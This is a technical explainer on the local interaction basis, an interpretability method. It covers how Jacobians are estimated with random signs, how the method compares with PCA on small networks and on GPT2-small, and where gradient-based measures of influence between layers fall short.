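$$M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_x \sum_{s,t=1}^{T} \sum_i \frac{\partial \hat f^{\,l+1}_{i,s}}{\partial \tilde f^{\,l}_{j,t}}\, \frac{\partial \hat f^{\,l+1}_{i,s}}{\partial \tilde f^{\,l}_{j',t}},$$

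where $T$ is the number of tokens in a sequence. The sum squares the effect for each pair of positions separately, so a positive effect at one position does not cancel a negative effect at another.

$M$ is no larger than before, but computing it involves far more derivatives. With 768 coordinates in both layers and 1,024 tokens, the Jacobian for one sequence has about $6 \times 10^{11}$ entries, which take up 2.5 terabytes as 32-bit numbers. A program can still discard entries as it goes, but an exact calculation has to compute every entry that isn't zero by design.

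### Replacing a sum over positions with random signs

One backward pass computes the gradient of a single number with respect to every input at every position. For each sequence and each coordinate $i$, the exact calculation needs a separate pass for each of the $T$ output positions $s$. Each pass returns $T$ gradient vectors, which makes $T^2$ in total. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this number with stochastic sources, a technique from particle physics.

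Fix one sequence and one coordinate $i$, and let $g_{s,t}$ be the gradient of the output at position $s$ with respect to the whitened activations at position $t$. The calculation needs $\sum_s g_{s,t}\, g_{s,t}^T$. Now draw a random sign $\phi_s$, either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, for every output position. The product $\phi_s \phi_{s'}$ is always 1 if $s = s'$, and averages to 0 otherwise. Therefore

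$$\sum_s g_{s,t}\, g_{s,t}^T = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_s \phi_s\, g_{s,t}\Big)\Big(\sum_{s'} \phi_{s'}\, g_{s',t}\Big)^T\right],$$

because all the cross terms average away. The vector in the first bracket is the gradient of one number, $\sum_s \phi_s \hat f_{i,s}$, so a single backward pass delivers it for every $t$. With $R$ draws of the signs, the cost falls from $T^2$ to $RT$.

Suppose there are two output positions, with gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ with respect to the same input. The exact sum is

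$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the two signs agree, the combined gradient is $\pm(3, 0)$, and if they differ it is $\pm(1, 2)$. The estimates are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Either one is badly wrong by itself, but their average is exactly right.

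### Why one draw is enough

For an MLP layer, a single draw of the random signs gives the exact answer. The MLP processes each token separately, so $g_{s,t}$ is zero unless $s = t$. Only one term is left in each bracket, and squaring removes its sign because $\phi^2 = 1$. The same holds for layer norm, so the random signs introduce error only in the attention layers.

This exactness depends on using signs. Gaussian random numbers also satisfy the averaging condition, but their squares are 1 only on average, so they would add noise even in an MLP. Dong and Liu made this argument in *Stochastic Estimation with Z_2 Noise* for a calculation in the theory of quarks involving a matrix with more than a million rows. Every kind of noise they compared had about the same error from off-diagonal terms, but random signs had no error from diagonal terms. In their test case, Gaussian noise needed 2.4 times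 as many random vectors as random signs for the same accuracy.

In attention layers the signs do add noise, and one could reduce it by raising $R$. It is better to spend the compute on new text. Let $A$ be the variance of the estimate from one sequence to the next and $B$ the extra variance from the signs. With $n$ sequences and $R$ draws on each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{A}{n} + \frac{B}{nR} = \frac{RA + B}{N},$$

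where $N = nR$ is the total number of draws and sets the cost. For a fixed $N$, this is smallest at $R = 1$. If $A = 4$, $B = 1$ and $N = 500$, then one draw on each of 500 sequences gives a variance of 0.01, while five draws on each of 100 sequences give 0.042. A new sequence brings a new set of signs anyway, so it reduces both kinds of error. The argument ignores the cost of the forward pass, which is fair here because hundreds of backward passes share each one. It also assumes that there is more text to be had.

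Bushnaq and colleagues used one random draw per sequence ($R = 1$) in all their experiments. They found that in attention layers the resulting error was typically small compared with the error from the finite dataset. This is consistent with the estimator's variance, since for a diagonal entry of $M$ the standard deviation from one draw on one sequence is at most 1.41 times the true value, and averaging over 500 sequences that contribute equally reduces this bound to about 6%.

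### Where the same trick failed

$M$ also sums over the coordinates $i$ of the next layer. Each coordinate needs its own backward pass, so GPT2-small needs at least 768 passes per sequence. Bushnaq and colleagues tried combining the coordinates with random signs too, but the errors were large even with as many random combinations as coordinates. They went back to the exact sum over $i$ and used random signs only for the positions.

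The failure is a little puzzling, and they give no reason for it. With 768 random combinations of 768 coordinates, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that on one sequence the matrix standing in for the identity has eigenvalues between about 0 and 4, when they should all be 1. But if the signs are fresh for each sequence and the sequences have similar gradients, averaging over 500 of them narrows the range to about 0.91 to 1.09. So the noise should be modest over the full sample, unless a few sequences dominate $M$ or the test used only a few. In any case, 768 random combinations have no advantage, because they take as many backward passes as the exact sum.

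Otto and colleagues, whose method for fluid simulations uses the same algebra as LIB, get useful results from random combinations of all the outputs. Each of their gradient samples starts from one random combination of the output variables at one randomly chosen future time. For a simulated jet with 100,000 variables, they ran only 120 backward simulations of 40 time steps each and kept the gradients from the intermediate steps as extra samples. More gradient samples and longer horizons gave similar or slightly better results.

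They needed so few samples partly because their reduced model of the jet has 40 coordinates, so only the strongest directions have to be accurate. They also rely on results about covariance matrices with a low effective rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. For such matrices, the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of variables. The two strengths in the worked example, 5.53 and 0.72, give an effective rank of 1.13, whereas 768 equal strengths would give 768.

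Those results bound the error relative to the largest eigenvalue. That is enough for someone who will discard the weak directions, but LIB treats every surviving axis as a candidate feature, even those a thousandth as strong as the largest. An error of 1% of the largest eigenvalue is ten times the strength of such an axis. Even for the jet, the results were sensitive to model size. Some sizes gave accurate predictions however the team sampled the gradients, while others produced models that diverged on some of the larger disturbances.

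### Data and compute

One forward pass per sequence gives all the activations needed for the PCA. Estimating the Jacobians takes at least 768 backward passes per sequence for each layer of GPT2-small, even with random signs. That comes to 384,000 passes per layer for the 500 sequences that Bushnaq and colleagues used, and it would have been 393 million with a separate pass for every output position. The Jacobian step took 24 GPU-hours.

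| | GPT2-small | TinyStories-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 64 |
| Text for the PCA | 51 million tokens | 99% of the dataset |
| Tokens for the Jacobians | 512,000 | 10 million |
| Sequences for the Jacobians | 500 | 50,000 |
| Sequences per dimension | 0.65 | 781 |

The last row matters more than one would expect from the token counts. Tokens in one sequence share a topic and a style, so 500 sequences of 1,024 tokens are much less varied than 512,000 independent tokens would be. Suppose a feature occurs in one sequence out of a thousand. The PCA sample of 50,000 sequences contains about 50 examples of it, but a sample of 500 sequences has a 61% chance of containing none. If the neurons that read the feature are inactive on all other text, their gradients there are close to zero. LIB then shrinks the feature's direction, because its activations vary but its estimated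 influence on the layer is small.

### How to tell that the sample is too small

The most direct test is to split the Jacobian sample in half, compute $M$ and its eigenvectors on each half, and compare the resulting axes. The absolute value of the dot product between two matching axes is 1 if they agree and averages about 0.03 for random directions in 768 dimensions. Axes with nearly equal strengths are poorly determined in any case, so one should compare the space they span together. Using the same fixed basis for the next layer in both halves isolates the error in a single step. Repeating the whole recursion on each half is a stricter test, because each layer's basis depends on the next layer's, and errors can propagate through about 72 transitions in GPT2-small.

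Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues already use this kind of replication. They accepted a physical concept in their neutrino model only after it passed tests on held-out data and reappeared when they retrained the feature extractor independently.

A further test is to repeat a check from the second step on new sequences, that the Gram matrix of the gradients with respect to $\hat f$ is the identity. This holds by construction on the sequences that built the basis, so if the new text is of the same kind, any departure from the identity is sampling error. If LIB fitted a strength of 0.01 to a direction whose true strength is 0.03, the corresponding diagonal entry on new data will be about 3. As with the variances in whitening, such errors should be worst among the weakest directions.

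Redrawing the random signs while keeping the same sequences shows how much of the disagreement comes from the signs. If the axes move about as much as they do with new sequences, the signs are the main source of error in that layer, and using more text will still reduce that error.

Results from a recent method, the Jacobian lens, suggest that which tokens go into the sample can matter more than how many. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average the Jacobian from a layer to the end of the network over 1,000 prompts and use the result to identify which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Their qualitative results were robust to the number of prompts. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), a self-described beginner tried the lens on GPT2-small. Going from 30 to 150 sequences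 left the results essentially unchanged, but skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the typical rank of the correct word in the early layers from about 8,320 to 408, though a simpler method still did better.

The lens averages gradients, in which positive and negative effects cancel, while LIB averages their products. The lens's numbers therefore don't apply to LIB. But both pool over positions, and LIB's sums include the first token. Refitting the basis without the first few positions is an easy way to see how much it depends on them. According to the same post, checking gradients in GPT-2's late layers by making small changes to the activations worked only in 64-bit arithmetic, because the activations there are so large that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the changes away.

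Sample size also complicates the comparison between the two language models. LIB did better on TinyStories-1M, but Bushnaq and colleagues could not tell whether the smaller model suited the method or the larger sample improved the basis. They didn't rerun GPT2-small with more data because even a gain as large as the one on TinyStories-1M would have fallen short of what they wanted. Matching the 50,000 sequences used for TinyStories-1M would have taken about 2,400 GPU-hours. It would take far less compute to refit LIB on TinyStories-1M with about 42 sequences, the same number per dimension as GPT2-small had. If the advantage disappeared, the small sample would be a likely cause of the weak results on GPT2-small.

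## Checking a finished basis against principal components

Someone who has computed a LIB needs to know whether the code follows the formulas and whether the result improves on PCA, which takes far less compute. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two bases on small transformers that do modular addition, on the photograph networks and on two language models. LIB improved on PCA most clearly on the photograph networks.

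### Sanity checks

The quickest check is that the covariance of $\tilde f$ is the identity, as already described for whitening errors. Plain PCA with rescaling also passes, so this check can find bugs but cannot show that LIB is better than PCA.

The next check is that LIB returns the same coordinates, up to sign, for any two consecutive layers where the second is a linear function of the first. The earlier proof covered networks that are linear throughout, but the result also holds for a single linear step inside a non-linear network. Suppose $\tilde f^{\,l+1} = K \tilde f^{\,l}$ with a constant matrix $K$. Both sides have identity covariance, so $K K^T = I$. The recursion $M^l = K^T M^{l+1} K$ then gives $V^l = V^{l+1} K$ with unchanged strengths, so the finished coordinates are equal.

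A user can create such a step in any network by treating the weighted sums that enter a non-linear function as a separate layer. PCA generally fails this test. For example, if the two neurons have a Gram matrix with 5s on the diagonal and 4s off it, and the next layer computes $2f_1$ and $f_2$, the leading principal component is proportional to $f_1 + f_2$ before the step and to $1.84 f_1 + 0.40 f_2$ after it. But LIB would also pass on a network with random weights, so passing isn't evidence that the coordinates are features.

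A third check is whether the directions recur on data not used to find them. For their neutrino network, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues averaged $J^T J$ over 8,000 events, where $J$ holds the gradients of the predicted neutrino direction, and kept an eigenvector only if it reappeared on a separate set of events. The leading axes from the two sets were 5.6 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The leading axis also accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity in the second set.

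Yet for the median event it captured none of that event's own sensitivity, because a minority of events with large gradients dominate the average. It also matched no physical concept they could name. Its recurrence therefore shows little more than that the sample was large enough to estimate the average reliably. Bushnaq and colleagues report no such split for LIB. They trained five networks on each of the two small tasks, which varies the network but not the sample.

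### Directions that lead nowhere

The modular-addition networks are one-layer transformers that read two numbers from 0 to 112 and output their sum modulo 113. Earlier researchers found that such networks tend to solve the task by turning the numbers into angles and computing waves such as $\cos(\omega(x + y))$ at a few frequencies $\omega$. This makes the task a good test for a basis, because we know roughly what it should find.

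To look for irrelevant directions, Bushnaq and colleagues drew each network as a graph whose lines show how strongly coordinates in neighbouring layers affect each other. Among the first 25 coordinates between the attention layer and the MLP, they counted those with visible lines coming in but none going out. They report 14 such coordinates for PCA across the five networks and 3 for LIB, though the PCA features they list by number total 15 (4, 2, 2, 1 and 6 per network). PCA had more than LIB in every network.

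By the paper's own account, the count is rough, because it relies on someone judging line widths and was expected to include some false positives. It also favours LIB by design, because LIB should rank a direction without influence below the first 25 or drop it. The result is good evidence that the second step works as intended on a real network, but it doesn't show whether the remaining 22 or so coordinates mean anything.

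### Measuring a connection with integrated gradients

The lines in those graphs come from integrated gradients. For one input $x$, the attribution of next-layer coordinate $i$ to current coordinate $j$ is

$$A_{ij}(x) = \hat f_j(x) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = \alpha \hat f(x)} d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the function from this layer's coordinates to the next layer's. One scales the whole activation vector up from zero to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the coordinate. The attributions to all of a layer's coordinates add up to $F_i(\hat f) - F_i(0)$, and the second term vanishes once the biases are inside the weights.

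Folding the biases in as a constant coordinate also changes the attributions. Suppose the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2 - 2)$, so the input $(5, 1)$ gives an output of 2. With the constant as a coordinate, the path scales the 2 along with $f_1$ and $f_2$, so the ReLU stays on throughout. The attributions are 5 to $f_1$, $-1$ to $f_2$ and $-2$ to the constant. With the bias left outside, the ReLU is on only for the second half of the path, and the attributions are 2.5 to $f_1$ and $-0.5$ to $f_2$. Both sets add up to the output of 2.

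When the biases are folded in and the activation is a ReLU, the gradient is the same at every point on the path, so the code can use the gradient at the data point instead of computing the integral. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this also works well enough for the GELU in GPT2-small. Attention layers still need the integral.

The edge between two coordinates is the root mean square of the attributions over the data:

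$$\hat E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_x A_{ij}(x)^2}.$$

Squaring stops positive and negative attributions on different inputs from cancelling. In a transformer some cancellation remains, because the formula adds the attributions from all earlier tokens before squaring. If a coordinate contributes $+3$ from one token and $-3$ from another, the edge is zero, although the matrix $M$ would still include both effects.

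### Removing connections one at a time

Bushnaq and colleagues delete edges to find out how many a network needs. Setting coordinate $j$ to zero would cut all its outgoing edges. Edge ablation instead removes only the edge from $j$ to $i$ by running the layer twice. The first run sets $j$ to zero and keeps only the output for $i$. The second leaves $j$ intact and keeps every other output. The combined outputs then pass through the rest of the network.

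Suppose the next layer computes $g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2)$ and $g_2 = f_1 + f_2$, and the activation $(f_1, f_2)$ is $(3, 1)$. Removing the edge from $f_1$ to $g_1$ lowers $g_1$ from 2 to 0 and leaves $g_2$ at 4. Removing any of the other three neuron-to-output edges also changes an output. In the rotated coordinates, the sum and the difference, the edges from the sum to $g_1$ and from the difference to $g_2$ can be removed without changing either output.

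There are too many subsets of edges to try them all, so the test removes edges in order of size, smallest first. A bisection search then finds the fewest edges needed to keep the accuracy or loss within a set tolerance. The search takes about 12 rounds for 3,600 edges and about 20 for 590,000. Each round runs the layer up to once for every coordinate in the next layer.

The result can mislead in three ways. If edge size is a poor guide to importance, the search removes a vital edge early and overestimates how many edges the network needs. Removing edges can also give the next layer activations that don't occur in normal use, a risk that Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. And the test removes edges between only one pair of layers at a time, so it doesn't show that the network would still work with edges removed between all layers at once.

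### Edge counts on the small networks

For modular addition the tolerance was 99.9% accuracy on the test sums, which allows about nine mistakes in 8,938. Across the attention layer, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in all five networks. Across the MLP, LIB needed fewer in three networks and PCA in the other two. If the two bases were equally good, LIB would need fewer edges in all five networks about 3% of the time, and in at least three of them half the time. The attention result therefore suggests that LIB is better there, but the MLP result doesn't favor either basis. Other tolerances gave similar results, and so did GIB on the one network for which Bushnaq and colleagues give its counts. A simpler test that removes whole coordinates gave LIB a slight lead that varied widely between networks.

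The result was clearer for the photograph networks, where LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers in all five networks. The tolerance was 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. About 25 edges per pair were enough, out of 3,600 possible between the two hidden layers.

These networks may be an easy case for LIB, though. They classify 46.6% to 48.4% of test photographs correctly, while logistic regression on the raw pixels, a linear method, reaches 41%. Because their non-linear functions add so little accuracy, the networks may behave almost linearly, and LIB provably finds the sparsest connections when layers are linear.

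The scaling of the coordinates may also have put PCA at a disadvantage. In the published modular-addition graphs, the PCA coordinates are the whitened $\tilde f$, each with variance 1 whether or not it matters. An attribution grows with the scale of its target coordinate but does not depend on the scale of its source coordinate. In the earlier example, the next layer has an important direction $a$ (strength 100) and a negligible one $b$ (strength 0.01), where $p$ feeds $a$ with gradient 1 and $q$ feeds $b$ with gradient 3. In whitened coordinates the edges have sizes 1 and 3, so the search removes the important edge, $p \to a$, first. In LIB coordinates they have sizes 10 and 0.3.

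If the edge counts used the same whitened coordinates, some of LIB's lead comes from its rescaling and would remain without the rotation. Multiplying each whitened principal component by its root-mean-square gradient, which is the square root of the matching diagonal entry of $M$, and counting edges again would test this. The test needs no new Jacobians, and it would probably reduce LIB's lead on networks where PCA keeps many useless directions.

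The best-known LIB graph needs a similar warning. It shows a modular-addition network in which groups of connected coordinates mostly separate the frequencies 49, 38 and 36. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this network from the five as the simplest. They found the groups with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for clusters with many internal connections and few between them, and they tuned one of its settings for this graph (0.5 instead of the default 1). The groups were less clear in the other four networks, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the grouping step does not work reliably.

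### Do the coordinates track one thing each?

In the modular-addition networks, one can test a coordinate's meaning without any judgement by eye. Its value depends only on the two input numbers, so a Fourier transform splits it exactly into waves, and the share of its variance in the largest wave says how close it is to tracking a single frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues counted the coordinates above 90% among the ten leading ones in each layer:

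| Basis | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

LIB's total is higher, 74 to 68, but without the last network PCA leads 63 to 61. The difference in that network arose in the layer before attention. Single frequencies matter most there because attention multiplies its inputs, so a mixture of frequencies would produce unhelpful cross-terms. In later layers a good feature may well combine several frequencies, so a low score there is not a failure.

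In the networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the thickest path in the LIB graph runs through coordinates that separate animals from vehicles. (Bushnaq and colleagues write that the dataset has five classes of each, but it has six animals and four vehicles.) They scored each coordinate by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other (0.5 is guessing). The network's own output reaches 0.946, and a single LIB coordinate in the final layer reaches 0.932. The PCA basis spreads this distinction across several coordinates.

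The coordinate separates the two groups well, but the animal-or-vehicle label explains only 54% of its variance. The rest could be noise or a second function. To find out which, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the coordinate's value on every photograph with the average for the photograph's true group. Accuracy on the ten-class task rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

That is about as much as one could hope for. The network distinguishes animals from vehicles 88.2% of the time and picks the right class in roughly 54% of those cases ($47.6 / 88.2$), so its accuracy would be about 54% if it always had the right group and did as well on the remaining photographs. The overwriting therefore seems to have corrected the animal-or-vehicle decision almost completely without damaging anything else, which fits the view that the leftover variance is mostly error. However, Bushnaq and colleagues did not report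 a control in which the best principal component is overwritten in the same way. Since the correction uses the true labels, some gain is likely with any coordinate that carries the distinction.

### Language models

For GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M the tolerance was an increase of 0.1 in the cross-entropy loss, which corresponds to cutting the probability of the correct next token by about 10% on average. Bushnaq and colleagues call this increase relatively large and the threshold arbitrary, useful only for comparing the two bases. The threshold applies to each pair of layers separately. GPT2-small has 24 attention and MLP layers, so if the increases added up, pruning all of them would raise the loss by 2.4.

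Within that tolerance, 80% to 95% of the edges in GPT2-small could be removed in either basis. LIB allowed slightly more removals, doing better in some early attention layers and in most MLP layers, but the results were noisy. In their web summary, Bushnaq and colleagues say that sparsity did not increase at all on this model.

Removing 80% to 95% of the edges still leaves too many to read. With 768 coordinates on each side of a layer, there are 589,824 possible edges, so between 29,000 and 118,000 remain. Bushnaq and colleagues could make little sense of the attention and MLP edges apart from the strong influence of token position.

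On TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. The LIB paper describes the improvement as going from about 80% of edges removed to about 90%, which halves the number left but is still less than the researchers wanted. Results for the layer-norm steps were mixed and differed between the two models, but these steps matter less because they are very sparse in both bases.

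To interpret the LIB coordinates at the start of GPT2-small's block 6, Bushnaq and colleagues collected text on which a coordinate took its highest, lowest and intermediate values. The first four coordinates track position in the text. Coordinate 105 was among the more readable of the rest. It peaks on the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Tupperware", with exceptions. Coordinate 109 looked like a detector for the word "Hawk" in its top examples, most of which came from the name of one graphics card, but its intermediate examples did not fit that interpretation at all. Of three more coordinates that they picked at random, two had no clear meaning, and the third had one only at its negative extreme.

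The principal components looked much the same, so on GPT2-small the second rotation did not make the coordinates any more interpretable. This judgement came from reading examples, without a score or a blind comparison, so it could have missed a small difference, but hardly one as large as the method was meant to deliver. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions.

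### What beating PCA is worth

LIB should at least beat PCA, since it begins with PCA and adds a step. But PCA is a weak baseline for a method that aims to find features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports that PCA did worse than most baselines, including sparse autoencoders, in recent benchmarks for detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. PCA sometimes beats sparse autoencoders at locating where a model handles something, but it generally does worse than simple methods that train on labelled examples.

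Even so, PCA can be hard to beat on a particular network. In the neutrino network of Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues, the tenth principal component identified events dominated by low-quality signals with an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.840 for the best sparse-autoencoder feature. For clean events, the autoencoder feature had the higher AUROC, 0.911 compared with 0.846.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not run the same tests on sparse autoencoders, but they say that, subjectively, sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than LIB's. They also left out the simplest baseline, the neurons themselves. That omission looks more serious now than in 2024, since Arora and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of language models already give sparse circuits. On the photograph networks, where each hidden neuron has its own ReLU, counting edges in the neuron basis would show how much of the sparsity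 LIB creates.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these comparisons or applied LIB to a new network. Related ideas have appeared separately. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues built their averaged gradient matrix without citing LIB, and Hamadouche and Hussain combined activations and gradients to shrink networks. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) also applies control theory to hidden layers, but it linearises around one chosen input at a time, so it doesn't need a basis that works for a whole dataset.

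Several of LIB's developers have since moved from studying activations to studying weights. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) cites two of their 2025 methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition, which split a network's parameters into parts instead of looking for better coordinates for each layer.

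## How well gradients measure influence between layers

LIB takes every gradient at a data point, so its rankings rely on a linear approximation, in which the response to a tiny change in an activation predicts the response to the much larger differences between inputs. In simple examples, this approximation can overstate or understate influence. It is also inexact in language models, but that probably explains only a small part of LIB's poor results on them.

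### How gradients can mislead

Suppose a layer has two whitened coordinates, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Each equals $+1$ on half of the inputs and $-1$ on the rest, independently of the other. The next layer computes $y_1 = \tanh(3f_1)$ and $y_2 = 0.1 f_2$, where tanh is an S-shaped function whose output levels off near $-1$ and $1$. On the data, $y_1$ switches between $-0.995$ and $0.995$, while $y_2$ switches between $-0.1$ and $0.1$.

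The slope of $\tanh(3f)$ is $3(1 - \tanh^2(3f))$. At both data points this is only about 0.03, so the connection contributes about 0.0009 to $M$. The linear connection has a slope of 0.1 everywhere and contributes 0.01. LIB therefore scores $f_2$ about 11 times higher than $f_1$, although $f_2$ produces only a hundredth as much output variance.

Steeper functions make this worse. With $\tanh(11f)$, the contribution is about $1.5 \times 10^{-16}$, below the code's default cutoff of $10^{-15}$, so LIB would delete a direction that switches an output from one extreme to the other.

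The error can also rotate the axes. Let the second output be $0.1(f_1 + f_2)$ instead. Then

$$M \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.0109 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the leading axis lies about 44 degrees from $f_1$, so the top coordinate is a nearly even mixture of the two. Yet $f_1$ accounts for 99% of the total output variance. If $M$ used the actual swing of $y_1$ instead of its slope at the data, the leading axis would be within one degree of $f_1$.

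Small, fast oscillations cause the opposite error. The function $0.01\sin(100f)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1. On Gaussian data it contributes 0.5 to $M$, 50 times as much as $0.1f$ does, even though its output variance is only a 200th as large. Something similar can happen in deep networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, describes "gradient shattering", where gradients fluctuate at high frequency.

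### Why gaps in the data matter

If a continuous function has different values at two points, it must have some slope between them. If the data are Gaussian, some inputs always fall in that region, so $M$ includes the steep part. The table compares the examples.

| Connection | Data | Output variance | Contribution to $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh(3f)$ | only $+1$ and $-1$ | 0.99 | 0.0009 |
| $\tanh(3f)$ | Gaussian | 0.75 | 1.57 |
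| $0.01\sin(100f)$ | Gaussian | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| $0.1f$ | either | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For Gaussian data, the inequality behind the earlier error bound implies that the output variance is at most the mean squared gradient. This rules out the tanh error, but the oscillation error can still occur because the mean squared gradient can be much larger than the variance.

Data spread evenly over an interval leave no gaps and weaken this guarantee only slightly, but separate clusters can break it. *Gradient-free Riemannian Langevin Sampler* (2026) works out the case of two Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1, centred at $-h$ and $+h$. After rescaling to unit variance, the worst-case ratio of output variance to mean squared gradient is at least

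$$\frac{e^{h^2/3}}{1 + h^2}.$$

This is 2 for $h = 3$, 160 for $h = 5$ and about 4,400 for $h = 6$.

The gap between clusters has to be fairly empty for gradients to underestimate influence enough to change the ranking. If each cluster in the tanh example has a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of zero, a few inputs land on the steep part of the tanh. The contribution to $M$ rises to about 0.09, and $f_1$ ranks first again.

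GPT2-small's activations have at least one extreme gap, between the first token of a sequence and the rest. The leading LIB coordinate tracks this difference. If that coordinate were purely binary, whitening would put the first token of a 1,024-token sequence 32 standard deviations from all the others. LIB still ranked the coordinate first, so gradients did not miss its influence.

### Saturated attention and gradients along a path

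The softmax in each attention head of a transformer, which turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1, can have flat spots. With two tokens whose scores differ by 10, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the derivative of either weight with respect to its own score is about 0.00005. The softmax is saturated, so its gradient is close to zero even though reversing the two scores would move nearly all the weight to the other token.

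AtP* (2024) documents the problem for methods that use gradients to find important components. For many keys and queries, the vectors from which a head computes its scores, the gradient estimate was small even though replacing the vector had a large effect. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network removed much of the error.

Gradients with respect to attention scores can also vanish without saturation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves this for cases where several tokens supply similar information. Raising one token's score takes weight from the others, and the effects on the output nearly cancel, even if the output depends strongly on each weight.

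In a comment on the web summary by Bushnaq and colleagues, a reader asked whether saturated softmaxes might explain LIB's failure. Bushnaq doubted it, because taking gradients along the entire path from a baseline to the actual activation gave qualitatively similar results. Bushnaq added that a saturated softmax does make the network insensitive to small changes, and that two nodes always connected through a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit, though that bit may be important.

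The one-bit argument is a weak defense of LIB. In the tanh example, $f_1$ passes on exactly one bit, but that bit accounts for 99% of the output variance. A query can also select one of 1,024 tokens, which can convey up to 10 bits.

The result about paths is stronger evidence, because a path from zero crosses the steep part of the tanh. The average slope of $\tanh(3f)$ between 0 and 1 is 0.995, and its square, 0.99, equals the output variance. Averaging the squared slopes gives 2.0. Either number would rank $f_1$ far above $f_2$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a similar example of a function that rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1. Integrating the gradient along the path recovers the full 0.993.

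The released code, *rib (LIB)*, includes path-based formulas named "(1-0)*alpha" and "(1-alpha)^2", where alpha is presumably the position along the path. These are the two faulty formulas mentioned earlier. The first produces stray edges, and the second has known counterexamples.

If Bushnaq's comparison used these formulas, it tested gradients at data points against flawed alternatives, and there are no published numbers. Even so, if saturation had hidden many important directions, a path-based basis would probably have looked noticeably different from the gradient-based one.

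The published graphs offer another way to look for saturation, because Bushnaq and colleagues compute the edges across attention layers with integrated gradients, while the basis itself uses gradients at data points. In the tanh example, with $y_1$ as a coordinate of the next layer, $f_1$ would have an edge of 0.995 despite ranking last. Strong edges from low-ranked coordinates would therefore be a warning sign of saturation. The published GPT2-small graph includes only the first 50 coordinates in each layer, so it can't be used to check for such edges.

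### How language models respond to small and large changes

A single layer is close to linear for small changes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the Jacobian of a transformer layer predicts the effect of small perturbations with an error of about 5%.

Some evidence also suggests that one layer's Jacobian changes little from input to input. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared the dominant directions of Jacobians at 50 inputs in each layer of Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in middle ones.

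They then used one fixed set of Jacobians per model to steer activations away from toxic text. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.16% to 0.18%, compared with 0.80% for a similar controller without Jacobians. A linear description can therefore be useful for changes large enough to alter a model's behaviour. But the controller measures the activation again at every layer, so it can correct for errors in the linear prediction. It also changes only the last token, so the experiment doesn't test influence between tokens.

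A layer can have similar Jacobians at two inputs and still be nonlinear between them. In the tanh example, the slope is the same at both data points, but moving from one to the other changes the output by 1.99 instead of the 0.06 predicted from that slope.

Departures from linearity are much larger across many layers. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs a linear map for each input that reproduces the model's output almost exactly, but the map is very different for nearby inputs.

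Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested GPT2-small, one of the models where LIB gave disappointing results. They rotated an activation from an early layer towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region was missing when they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

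In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an early-layer activation step by step from its value on one prompt to its value on another. For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, it changed nearly linearly. The jumps became sharper with training and model size, and did not appear in untrained models. Real networks can therefore behave like the tanh example, with flat regions around actual activations and a steep region between them.

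Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the effect in GPT-2 Large. The flat regions formed gradually, becoming flatter with each layer. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the flat regions, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The MLP Jacobians were also largest somewhere between the two prompts, where $M$ would have few or no data points.

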